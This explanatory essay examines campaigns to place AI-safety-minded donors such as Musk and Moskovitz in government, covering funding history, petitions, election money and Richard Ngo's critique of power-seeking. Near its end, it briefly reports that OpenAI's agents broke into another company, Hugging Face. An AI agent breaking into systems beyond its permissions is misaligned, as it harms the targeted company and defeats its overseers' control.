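# Recruiting wealthy donors and tech figures to carry AI safety into government: the arguments and the risks

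## Who is recruited, for what roles, and why donors

AI safety advocates campaign for measures against catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Many of them regard AI as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Most of their political work is conventional, such as writing policy papers, briefing legislative staff and lobbying for bills. Some have also tried the more direct approach of finding a rich or famous person who already shares their worry and trying to get that person into public office, an advisory post or a meeting with the president. They want such a person mainly for his or her influence over others.

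In November 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that advocates for policy on emerging technology, launched a petition asking President-elect Donald Trump to make Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, his special adviser on AI. The post did not exist yet. In ARI's announcement, *New Campaign Calls for Musk’s Appointment as Advisor on AI*, MacKenzie set a goal of 10,000 signatures within a month and described Musk as someone who had both built AI and warned about it.

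The other case is a draft campaign, an organised effort to persuade someone who is not a candidate to run for office. In 2026 a contributor to online AI safety forums began asking readers to sign a petition for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, to run for president in 2028. A longer essay, *Draft Moskovitz*, argues that even a losing run would be worthwhile. Richardson (2025), in *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics*, had already said he liked the idea of a presidential candidate whose platform was preventing AI from killing everyone, ideally alongside candidates for Congress from both parties, though he doubted it would happen.

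### Four roles

The two campaigns ask for quite different things, and it is easy to lump both together with two quieter kinds of influence.

A candidate for office has to win over voters who mostly care about issues other than AI, but gains authority of his own if elected. A president picks officials, signs or vetoes bills, and has no superior to persuade. Moskovitz is the example here, and the field of possible candidates was narrower than it looks because the US constitution reserves the presidency for natural-born citizens. That rules out Musk, who was born in South Africa, and most of the other foreign-born rich people who worry about AI.

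The president alone chooses his advisers, so the petition for Musk had to persuade only him, however many people signed it. He can also stop listening to an adviser at any time. One possible title for such an adviser is "AI czar," the informal name for an official who coordinates a government's AI policy. At least one supporter of the Moskovitz draft has suggested that job for him if he can't become president. Someone with companies to run might well enter government as a special government employee, a temporary federal official who may serve at most 130 days in a year and works under lighter ethics rules than regular staff.

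The private go-between holds no post but has a leader's ear because of money, fame or friendship. Moskovitz has also played this role. In February 2024 he met President Joe Biden at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco, where the stated subject was AI safety. The two had never met before, although Moskovitz had spent more than $50 million to elect Biden in 2020 (perhaps twice that, counting gifts that donors need not disclose). The journalist who broke the story thought the underlying question was whether Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, would give on that scale again. Soon afterwards the couple reportedly gave the Biden campaign at least one cheque for $929,000. Moskovitz said only that they had been excited to meet the president and thank him for his work. The link to donations is the journalist's interpretation, but it fits the way this role operates, since donors can get meetings about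 AI with politicians who want their money.

Funders can help bring AI safety into government without meeting politicians, and some do so by funding experts. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the largest grant-maker in the field. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the experts it has supported.

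Other funders pay for elections. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to a July report, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It can therefore buy advertisements for a candidate but not pay the candidate's staff. Donors who want to help pay for staff must give "hard money" directly to the campaign, under a legal cap. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counts 302 such donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, totalling more than $880,000, and a smaller stream from OpenAI employees.

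AI safety groups and individual donors have spent a total of $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the 2026 election cycle, according to figures Curi published in October (*AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026). Some of these donors say they are reacting to money on the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he got involved after seeing the early fundraising of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes restrictive AI rules. He had watched crypto money sway candidates in 2024 and did not want that to happen again.

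The size of the donations gives his worry some basis. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it $50 million. Those few donors gave more than the safety side has spent this cycle. However, Curi found that the groups favouring faster AI development had spent less than their opponents expected, and Leading the Future still held more than $31 million at the end of June.

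People confuse these roles largely because one person can fill several of them. Moskovitz has been a funder for a decade, has acted as a go-between at least once, and is now someone others are trying to draft. Musk was a funder before anyone proposed him as an adviser. But a good record in one role is weak evidence that someone will do well in another. A donor who funds research needs only money and some judgement about grantees, while an adviser has to use his influence with the president on AI when he could use it on something else.

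### Where the rich sympathisers came from

Advocates turn to donors partly because some donors took an interest in AI safety before politicians did. In the early 2010s, when hardly any politician had a view on whether machines might one day escape human control, a few wealthy people in technology already did, and they paid for the first institutes to work on the question.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his money as a co-founder of Skype, was among the earliest donors. Fortune (2020) lists him as a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts, a donor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an early backer of OpenAI. These were a good share of the organisations in the field at the time. In the discussion under *Jaan Tallinn's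 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he recalls that when he took up the subject, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more at Oxford. His giving has grown a good deal since, and he reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, compared with a commitment of $42 million that he had tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether.

Tallinn has also invested in AI companies, and he has described his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks the world needs his philanthropy more if AI advances faster, which is also when such investments should earn the most.

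Musk made the first very large donation. In October 2014 he likened work on AI to "summoning the demon" and said it might be humanity's biggest threat. Three months later he gave FLI $10 million for a worldwide research programme, and socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) included the remark in its report of the gift. The announcement came on 15 January 2015, just after an FLI conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter on safe AI from leading researchers. Musk said he agreed with the researchers, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015).

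Elon Musk was already an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when he funded a $10 million research programme in 2015. Most of the money was to go to technical research and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the centre's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015). Some of it funded policy work within months. In July, the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge received £1 million for technical and policy research from a pool jointly funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

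The *Finances* page of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits Musk with seed funding for what it calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. FLI now rules out donations from any AI company, and the same page names Musk's SpaceXAI as one of them. FLI's largest donor by far is now Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and he has no role in its decisions.

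Moskovitz and Tuna came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. EA was a main early source of money for AI safety. Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008 and started Asana, which makes project management software. Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, has run the couple's giving since 2011. Forbes India's *Change agents* lists her three tests for choosing a cause: how many people it affects, how few others already work on it, and whether philanthropy could make real progress.

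A decade ago AI risk scored very high on the second test. Berger reconstructs the reasoning in his interview with Smith: the probability looked low, but the outcome would be so large that it justified the attention anyway. This is the ordinary arithmetic of expected value, in which one multiplies the size of an outcome by its chance. It is also why EA donors funded AI safety years before the issue had a constituency. Berger even argues that philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical case that would not win over half the electorate. (That is a fair defence of a grant. It is an awkward starting point for a presidential candidate.)

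The couple's first AI gifts were small by their standards. Forbes India reports that they gave $1 million to FLI and then, in 2017, $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit, when OpenAI professed a sharp focus on safety. Moskovitz also bought shares in Anthropic. The couple now make almost all their grants on the recommendation of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and which they still mainly fund. It has given away $7 billion so far, Smith reports, and global health has received the largest share of the couple's money.

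Funding for AI is catching up fast, though. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when the organisation directed a little over $1 billion to all causes. In May 2026 a staff recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, projected around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from the couple's foundation alone, although Berger had warned in his March letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. The May post also presents a shortage of staff to vet grants as the main limit on spending. Even half of that $1 billion would be far more than the field had when Musk made his donation.

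One grantee's accounts give some idea of how few people have funded AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors* counts 4,813 contributors over the institute's history. Open Philanthropy gave $15.9 million, Buterin $5.4 million and Tallinn $1.6 million in his own name, with another $3.4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving. When people in this field look for someone with both the conviction and the standing to reach a president, they start from a short list, and they already know most of the people on it because those people have been funding the work.

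Donors who are sympathetic to AI safety may still disagree about policy. In 2023 Musk and Tallinn signed an FLI letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but Moskovitz did not. That same year, he and Tallinn both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tuna likes to compare AI to nuclear power. She told Forbes India that early accidents led America to regulate the nuclear industry almost out of existence, and that more thoughtful rules at the start might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. An advocate who wants to halt AI development and one who wants audits of new models could both see her as an ally, but her position could not satisfy both.

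Moskovitz doesn't seem to relish the political side of this either. In 2016, before committing $20 million to groups backing Hillary Clinton, he wrote that he and Tuna had "reservations about anyone using large amounts of money to influence elections". He still gave the money, and later regretted getting involved so late.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement over this strategy is about whether the recruit will act. A billionaire gives up nothing by wanting AI to be safe until that goal competes with something else he wants from the same politician, and his public statements are a poor guide to what he will do then. Reuters notes that Brockman signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House on OpenAI's behalf while the group he had helped to fund was spending millions to elect opponents of restrictions on AI. Brockman was never the safety movement's recruit, so his case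 doesn't show how Musk or Moskovitz would act, but recruiters have to worry about the same kind of gap between what a donor says and what he does.

The people with the deepest knowledge of AI and the most money to spend on it also tend to have a financial stake in it. Musk runs an AI company, and Moskovitz's Anthropic shares are now held in a non-profit vehicle, which Tuna says is meant to dispel any perception of a conflict. Even if both men are sincere, such arrangements might not satisfy the law or voters if either took office.

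People also disagree about what the money buys. Eliosoff thinks it lets politicians speak without fear of a richer opponent, while critics describe much the same spending as an attempt to buy policy. Which view is closer to the truth depends on what officials did because of the donations, and that is hard to establish for any donor on any side.

Finally, a famous backer brings his reputation as well as his money. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) relays the charge that Moskovitz's circle is behind a coordinated campaign of AI "doomerism". Berger concedes to Smith that the EA label "has a lot of baggage", some of it left by Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire and EA donor now in prison. A senator who might have backed a bill on its merits then also has to consider whether to be publicly associated with Moskovitz.

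## The case for putting a sympathetic billionaire in power

Kuperman, the forum contributor who wants to draft Moskovitz, makes the fullest argument for getting an ally into the White House. His *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) is written for people who think elections are a waste of time, even though they agree with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that only strict, globally enforced law can stop AI from wiping out humanity. Kuperman asks them who will pass that law. He is less sure than Yudkowsky that AI will cause extinction, but he thinks anyone who does believe it needs a political movement, and that the movement should shift effort from persuading politicians to replacing them.

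In an earlier, longer essay, he argues that the new politician should be Moskovitz. His conclusion rests on half a dozen claims, some much stronger than others.

### Why a president, and why soon

The essay argues that competition keeps AI companies from being careful on their own. The first company to build a transformative system could use it to speed up its own research, use the improved system to speed it up again, and end with a commanding economic lead. A company that stops for more safety tests may lose to one that doesn't, and then its safer model makes little difference. Only a government can slow all the companies together. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, saying that only regulation can force the big companies to do more safety research.

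The author also objects to letting a few executives choose how much risk everyone else runs. If the head of an AI company or someone in his family had a cancer that present medicine can't cure, he would have a strong private reason to hurry even where society would rather wait. This is an odd argument for electing a tech billionaire, though a president at least answers to voters and courts. The author then points to the size of the state, and sees no reason why Washington couldn't spend $100 billion a year on AI safety research, which would be less than 15% of the defence budget. He puts the National Science Foundation's spending on it at $20 million for 2023 and 2024.

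A president could do some of this alone. Emergency economic powers would let him block exports of advanced chips, and the Defense Production Act would let him make companies disclose more about their models. He would need Congress for the rest, and the essay assumes that if Moskovitz won, he would bring in majorities in both houses, which is a lot to expect of a newcomer. Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, thinks the executive has many ways to control AI companies without Congress, so his case doesn't depend on those majorities. He has no particular candidate in mind. He advises electing a president from either party who shares the concern, and using the time through 2027 to find or convince one.

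The forum post that launched the Moskovitz petition argues for acting soon, citing forecasts that put even odds on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) by the early to mid-2030s. That leaves one or two presidential terms, and whoever wins in 2028 has a decent chance of winning again in 2032. Herd similarly places much of the probability of AGI arriving between 2029 and 2033.

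However, the plan depends on AGI arriving within a fairly narrow window. Advocates would have time to build support in the ordinary way if AGI comes in the 2040s, but the new president would take office too late if it comes before January 2029. McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that some of the people funding AI safety politics think the 2028 election may never take place, because AI might kill or enslave humanity first.

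### Why not leave it to someone else

The essay next claims that the likely nominees don't care about AI safety. Its main Republican example is Vice President JD Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said almost nothing on the subject. Among Democrats, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing from developers who spend more than $100 million on a model. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has suggested that AI may be a bubble.

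This picture soon became outdated. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* contrasts Vance's speech with the administration's second thoughts after a new frontier model arrived. A commenter under Herd's post listed the front-runners and their odds on the prediction market Kalshi. Newsom, at 9%, vetoed SB 1047 but a year later signed a weaker successor, which became the first law to regulate the leading AI developers directly. Senator Jon Ossoff, at 11%, has pressed the White House for mandatory screening of DNA orders, to make it harder to build a bioweapon with AI's help. Ocasio-Cortez, at 13%, has proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress passes a long list of protections. Rubio was also at 13%. Vance led at 22%, and the commenter says Vance has read *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI development, and still favours speed.

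So "indifferent" is too strong, at least for the Democrats, though few of them share the specific fear of extinction. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* notes that when Senator Bernie Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez released the data-centre bill, Sanders talked at length about existential risk, while she used the word "existential" for deepfakes, immigration raids and electricity bills. Transformer also gives the bill virtually no chance of becoming law. Still, a president could slow AI down without fearing extinction. Ocasio-Cortez has a much lower opinion of the technology than Moskovitz does and has proposed something far more drastic than anything he has publicly supported.

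According to the essay, public pressure works too slowly. The civil rights movement took about ten years to get from the Supreme Court's 1954 school desegregation ruling to its landmark laws, and American women waited 72 years from the Seneca Falls Convention to the vote. AI safety is more abstract than either cause. And if mass unemployment did lead people to protest, the AI companies could buy them off with a universal basic income without reducing the danger.

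Kuperman later added that Congress often ignores majorities even when they exist. Most Americans have favoured legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. Since 1999, more Americans have wanted to end the embargo on Cuba than to keep it, but it remains in place. Regulators banned chrysotile asbestos only in 2024, decades after its dangers were known. These are good examples of inertia, but they support making politicians fear for their seats. A group that funded challengers in a dozen House primaries could do that just as well as a billionaire running for president.

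Opinion on AI has also moved faster than the essay's history suggests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) relays figures from the Democratic pollster David Shor in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. In one week of autumn 2026, after an AI researcher resigned with a public warning, the importance voters attach to AI rose as much as it had over the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. The rise followed a viral news story and may not last, but it happened without a presidential candidate.

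The essay rates professional lobbying no higher. It cites the political scientist Amy McKay's estimate that it takes 3.5 lobbyists supporting a new proposal to offset one opposing it, and adds that industry will have more lobbyists because it has more money. That is surely true in absolute terms, but McHugh found safety advocates describing themselves as "not capital constrained". He reports that Anthropic alone has given $40 million to Public First Action, a network of safety-minded political groups, and Anthropic's coming stock market flotation could enrich many more of their donors. The movement may therefore be short of credible candidates rather than money.

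### What Moskovitz would bring

According to the essay, credible candidates are scarce because most people who know AI safety well are researchers with no public profile and no experience of running anything large. Moskovitz has built two companies and has funded the field for a decade. He could also start a campaign without spending his first year asking for donations. Forbes India puts his personal fortune at $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion in the couple's foundation, which can't legally spend it on his campaign. He stepped down as Asana's chief executive in 2025, so he may also have the time.

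Moskovitz's own money would free him from donors and get his name on television. He would still have to win over voters, though, and self-financed candidates have often lost. The author admits that great wealth could be a liability in a Democratic primary and claims only a "non-zero chance" of the nomination, based on the hope of a weak field. Opponents could attack Newsom over California's housing costs and the number of people leaving the state, and Ocasio-Cortez over doubts about whether she can win nationally. Moskovitz would be an outsider with no controversial votes to defend, and the author finds him thoughtful and personable in interviews.

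The essay also addresses effective altruists who care more about malaria or factory farming. Moskovitz has given over $1 billion to global health and over $100 million to farmed animals, and as president he could rebuild the foreign aid programmes that the Trump administration took apart. The essay argues that a campaign probably wouldn't drain money from those causes, since Moskovitz would probably first cut his other political spending ($39 million in the 2024 cycle) or his AI safety grants. This is less reassuring for AI safety groups, because Moskovitz is their largest funder and might pay for his campaign by cutting their grants.

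### A campaign that loses

The author expects Moskovitz to lose, so much of the case depends on what a losing campaign could achieve. In a crowded field, he might gather enough support to bargain with the eventual nominee, perhaps for a promise on AI policy or the post of AI czar. Debates and press coverage would introduce AI safety to people who had never heard of it, and later candidates would have an example to follow. If the campaign didn't catch on, he could drop out before spending very much. The petition is a cheap first test of whether anyone wants him to run.

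Herd describes how attention might turn into policy, though he is discussing AI-conscious campaigns in general. He says that if voters cared about AI as much as immigration, which was the top issue for only 7% in one survey, candidates would start talking about it and hiring people who understand it. They might then come to believe what they were saying, because people tend to bring their beliefs into line with their public positions. This seems plausible for a politician with no settled view, but less so for Vance, who already has one.

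Bargaining power is harder to gain from a campaign than attention. Democratic rules have long given delegates only to candidates who reach 15% of the vote in a state or district, so someone polling at 2% leaves the race with little to trade besides an endorsement. Moskovitz also has some bargaining power already. A donor on his scale can meet a president without running against him, as Moskovitz did in 2024, and could ask a nominee to appoint an AI czar (or offer to be one) in exchange for support. The fallback should count only the influence a campaign would add to that.

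### The petition for Musk

ARI had a much shorter path to power, because Trump had already won and Musk was already close to him when it launched its petition. The Hill's *Petition urges Trump to make Musk special adviser on AI* reports that Musk had put millions into a super PAC he founded, which led the campaign's get-out-the-vote efforts in swing states, and had used his social network X to spread Trump's message. Musk was going to have influence whatever ARI did, and ARI used the petition to try to direct some of it toward AI.

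ARI's president was Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, which makes its choice of Musk more striking. *The push for Elon Musk to lead American AI policy is already starting* (Feiner, 2024) describes a blog post in which the group's policy analyst David Robusto explained why he thought Musk's commitment to safety ran deep. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, called for a moratorium on training more advanced systems, and backed SB 1047. His support for SB 1047 is probably the best evidence. In a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), Musk called the bill a "tough call" that would upset some people, said California should probably pass it anyway, and added that he had favoured AI regulation for over 20 years. The bill was aimed at the most expensive models, so it would presumably have bound his own company, xAI, in time. It would also have bound OpenAI, which he was suing, and Feiner reports that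 critics consider his positions on AI largely self-interested.

Robusto conceded that Musk had said little about which policies he wanted, apart from a dedicated AI safety agency. He took this as an encouraging sign that Musk's thinking was still evolving and that public debate could shape it. He also hoped that if Musk ended up cutting federal spending instead of advising on AI, he might make smaller cuts to agencies that matter for AI safety, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But if ARI could still shape Musk's views, so could anyone else near the president. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) reported that Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, was counting on Musk to argue for tight controls on AI, while Trump supporters who saw safety rules as burdensome considered him an ally in opposing them.

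ARI's petition to make Musk an AI adviser acknowledged his conflicts of interest but argued that he would be an invaluable asset with "proper mechanisms in place", according to Fox Business' *Petition calls for Trump admin to appoint Musk as AI adviser*. The phrase leaves open whether Musk would have to sell shares, give up control of xAI or only sit out certain meetings. Transformer later urged Musk to take over the AI part of the portfolio held by David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar. It granted that xAI would present conflicts but thought that "in this administration" they seemed easy enough to overcome. That may have been a fair prediction about whether Trump would appoint Musk, but it doesn't address whose interests Musk would serve in office. In May 2026, he was among the executives who got Trump to cancel an AI safety order, according to X-Risk Daily's *Trump abruptly cancels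 AI safety executive order after pressure from Musk, Zuckerberg* (2026).

### If the powerful are in danger too

Some readers of these posts think the effort may be unnecessary, because powerful people have the same reason to fear AI as everyone else. They argue that on most issues the public has to hope leaders will care about harms they will never suffer themselves, but extinction would kill leaders' families too. A commenter under Herd's post concludes that a president who understood this would act vigorously even if voters were indifferent and the AI companies spent billions on lobbying. As a precedent, the commenter notes that no leader has ever chosen to start a nuclear war between the great powers.

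For someone who accepts this, the task is to inform the elite. A billionaire who can call a president directly is a useful messenger, even if he doesn't hold office.

Another commenter replied that every niche interest group thinks its own issue is the ultimate threat, and that successful politicians have met dozens of these groups and learned to ignore them. A senator with no technical training has no good way to tell which fantastical claims are true. The first commenter answered with examples of people who came to believe in the danger without ever having been AI researchers, including Jaan Tallinn. But Tallinn sought out the problem and had years to study it, while a president gets a short briefing among many others.

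*Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* makes a similar objection. If leading researchers can't agree on how dangerous AI is, politicians who know less and hear more from lobbyists are unlikely to reach a confident view by themselves. Kuperman adds that politicians are unusually safe from automation, since no AI can legally run for office. This is true but irrelevant, because it explains why they might not worry about job losses, and the argument he is answering is about their children dying.

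There is now some evidence that information alone can move lawmakers, without a billionaire being elected first. Mowshowitz quotes an account by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, of a meeting in Washington with one member of Congress. Around six members had come by the end, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" such as how much time was left. The book had already persuaded Representative Greg Casar of the risk. But alarmed lawmakers are still a long way from passing legislation, and they came to the meeting after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, which frightened people more than any book had.

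### What readers objected to

The forum posts supporting Moskovitz drew criticism. One reader called "co-founder of Facebook" a bad backstory for a presidential candidate and said he had no chance. Kuperman answered that Moskovitz had left in 2008 and that little of the company's bad reputation attached to him. The response was that voters would link him to Mark Zuckerberg, fairly or not, and that the EA label had also become a liability since the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The departure date is a reasonable defence against the complaint about Facebook, but it doesn't address his ties to EA, which he still funds.

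Others asked whether Moskovitz had any record of political skill. They thought someone who understood one problem deeply but had never held office was better suited to being an adviser than a president, who has to deal with everything else as well. Kuperman partly conceded the point, saying Moskovitz would at the very least make a decent AI czar. He didn't know Moskovitz personally but said he seemed competent, empathetic and committed to giving. Asked why he hadn't picked Sanders, the best-known politician to side with AI safety, Kuperman said Sanders was probably too old. He said state legislators with good records on AI, such as California's Scott Wiener, lacked the executive experience and stature.

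The movement's big donors seem to share the readers' doubts, because they have turned to a politician. McHugh reports that after the 2026 midterms, large AI safety donor groups were urging Brad Carson to run for president, and that he was likely to do so. Carson's organisation had petitioned for Musk two years earlier. He is an Iraq veteran and a former undersecretary of the Army, but he left Congress in 2005, and one person familiar with his plans called the run a "keyhole shot". He would also depend on other people's money, some of it from Anthropic, and in Politico's polling, Americans don't notably distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies. Backing a veteran politician instead of a billionaire therefore addresses the complaint about experience but not the one about tech money.

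The hardest objection came from a reader who agreed about the danger but wanted to know whether Moskovitz would loudly support an international agreement to pause AI, if one had a good chance of working. Moskovitz hadn't signed the 2023 pause letter, and he had put early money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the reader thought he had helped to start the race he was now supposed to stop. "I want to hear him say it first," the reader wrote. Kuperman pointed to the one-sentence statement on extinction that Moskovitz did sign, and to favourable remarks about pausing on his Bluesky account. On Anthropic, he replied that years of funding safety work should count for more than the shares, which no longer affect Moskovitz's own wealth. The shares are held in a non-profit vehicle, and Forbes India valued them at about $500 million in November 2025. But a voter who wants a pause needs to know Moskovitz's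 policy, and a few social media posts are weak evidence of what he would do as president.

### One per cent against ten

A commenter on *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* illustrated the trade-off with a hypothetical election in which Trump and Biden each have a 50% chance of winning and neither would otherwise do anything about AI safety. Plan A gives whichever of them wins a 10% chance of accepting a treaty against superintelligence. The commenter wouldn't vote for Plan B, which gives Yudkowsky a 1% chance of winning and changes nobody else's mind.

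In general, and leaving side benefits out for now, backing the long shot is the better choice only if

(rise in the ally's chance of winning) × (chance that he acts in office) > (rise in the chance that a likely winner acts).

If the ally is certain to act, the left side is 1% × 100% = 1%, against 10% on the right, so Plan A is ten times better. If he has only a 50% chance of acting, Plan A is twenty times better. The calculation slightly overstates the ally's value, because it leaves out any chance that the person he displaces would have acted. The 1% may also be too high for Moskovitz. By another commenter's reading of the prediction markets, everyone outside the top 10 to 20 contenders together has less than a 20% chance of winning the presidency.

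Now add the fallback. Let *f* be the amount by which a losing campaign raises the chance that the actual winner acts, whether through publicity, bargaining or a job as AI czar. The campaign loses 99 times in 100, so to match Plan A it needs

1% + (99% × *f*) = 10%, which gives *f* ≈ 9.1%.

If Moskovitz lost, he would have to raise the chance that the winner acts by about nine percentage points, nearly as much as the whole of Plan A, and this fallback would account for 90% of the campaign's value. If all of that increase came from his becoming AI czar, and a losing run gave him a one-in-five chance of getting the job, then having him in the job would have to raise the chance of action by about 45 points, which is a lot to expect from an official the president can ignore.

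The argument depends most on the 10% figure, which the commenter made up as an example. If ordinary persuasion could achieve only 2%, *f* would need to be just 1%, which a losing campaign might well achieve.

Kuperman's reply bears on this number. He says the two plans aren't exclusive, and that persuasion has no real prospect unless a campaign like Moskovitz's is at least in the news, because most politicians won't care until voters plainly do. If persuasion alone is worth 2 points and persuasion alongside a losing campaign is worth 10, the campaign adds almost 9 points, counting its small chance of victory, and looks like an excellent idea. If persuasion alone is worth 9, the campaign adds about 2, and advocates would have to ask what else the same money and attention could do. The crowd at Soares's meeting is some evidence that politicians can start to care without a candidate to prompt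 them.

Musk needed no votes, and his access to Trump was close to certain, so the petition could do little to improve his chances of getting it. The outcome depended almost entirely on whether he would press for safety and whether Trump would listen.

The value of *f* could also be negative. One reader of the Moskovitz petition was very unsure whether its net effect would be positive or negative, given Moskovitz's ties to Anthropic. If politicians concluded from a failed run that AI safety was a billionaire's hobby, and this lowered the winner's chance of acting by just over one percentage point, it would cancel the entire expected benefit of the 1% chance of victory.

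## The case for persuading politicians and the public instead

A billionaire's failed campaign could leave politicians more reluctant to take up AI safety. Some people in the movement think nearly every attempt to put an ally in power carries a similar risk. They would rather persuade voters and the politicians already in office. The campaign to draft Moskovitz dismisses this approach as too slow.

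### Ngo's warning

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo claims that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He means that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring people who worry about AI when hiring and making grants, keeping research secret, and recruiting students.

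Ngo grants that nobody gets anything done without some of this. He thinks AI safety does more of it than most advocacy movements, partly because its members reason backwards from the outcome they want, and more power nearly always looks useful from there. Many also believe the rest of the world won't act until it is too late. And the movement has drawn on a small elite with similar motives, since the danger is too abstract to attract a crowd. (He doesn't compare AI safety with any other movement in detail, so the claim that it is unusual rests on his judgement.)

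Outsiders can't easily tell a sincere group gathering power to prevent extinction from a selfish one using extinction as an excuse, because both do much the same things. Ngo argues that people therefore defend themselves against both. They look at who would gain power from a proposal and discount the arguments for it. He considers this a useful habit because such arguments are often invented afterwards. He counts public criticism of billionaire philanthropy among these defences, along with conspiratorial journalism about AI safety and the rise of the open-source AI movement. In his view, avoiding bad publicity can do more harm than the publicity itself, but the damage to a movement's reputation adds up.

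He also expects the power struggles to intensify. People who took advanced AI seriously early on could gain influence easily, because few others saw control over AI as power worth fighting for. As that changes, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in, and seeking power will bring both larger possible gains and a greater chance of losing badly. A donor who raised AI safety with a president in 2024 had little competition, but by 2026 he would have been competing with the head of every large AI company.

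Ngo recommends putting more effort into legitimacy, meaning informing the public and building mechanisms that keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also recommends giving more weight to decision-makers' competence and less to whether they are worried about AI now, since events will make them worry later. In a later addition, which he says may matter most in practice, he warns against thinking it is your job to "ensure" that things go well. He argues that people who think this way will want to control others who might spoil the plan, and that the attempt backfires, making them more worried and more controlling.

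Ngo wrote before either the Musk petition or the Moskovitz draft, but his argument counts against both. Recruiting a donor for office combines two of his examples, money and influence in government, in one person. Kuperman also starts from Moskovitz's concern about AI and then argues that he would make a capable president, whereas Ngo would look for a capable president first and trust events to make that person concerned.

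When readers pressed him, Ngo admitted that this approach has drawbacks. Putting competence first means trying less hard to get "your" person into power, and putting legitimacy first makes it harder to carry out your own ideas when others disagree. These drawbacks could be very serious for someone who expects AGI within one or two presidential terms.

### What his critics replied

Ngo worked at OpenAI when he published the essay, and an AI company has an obvious interest in safety advocates seeking less power over it. His job is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Ngo disclosed the job at the top of the essay and said the company hadn't reviewed it. He also wrote that the big AI companies are strongly power-seeking themselves, and that this is a large part of why society distrusts them. He concentrated on the safety community because people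 already expect such behaviour from companies.

Another critic thought Ngo had stretched the word "power-seeking" too far. If Alice wants to work in housing policy and goes to networking events to find a job, hardly anyone would call this a bid for power or resent her for it. The critic suspected Ngo of switching between a bold claim, that anything which increases your influence provokes resistance, and a modest one, that some ways of seeking influence have social costs which advocates underestimate. The critic agreed with the modest claim.

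Ngo answered with the puzzle about heaps. One grain of sand isn't a heap, but a million grains are, and nobody can say which grain made the difference. Similarly, Alice isn't seeking power when she goes to one event, but she is if she takes every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she can find. He objected to a pattern that AI safety shows much more than other communities. He also rejected the modest version of his claim. He said an individual can often avoid resentment through social skill, but a movement mostly can't, and people who think they can gain power cleverly enough to avoid it are usually fooling themselves.

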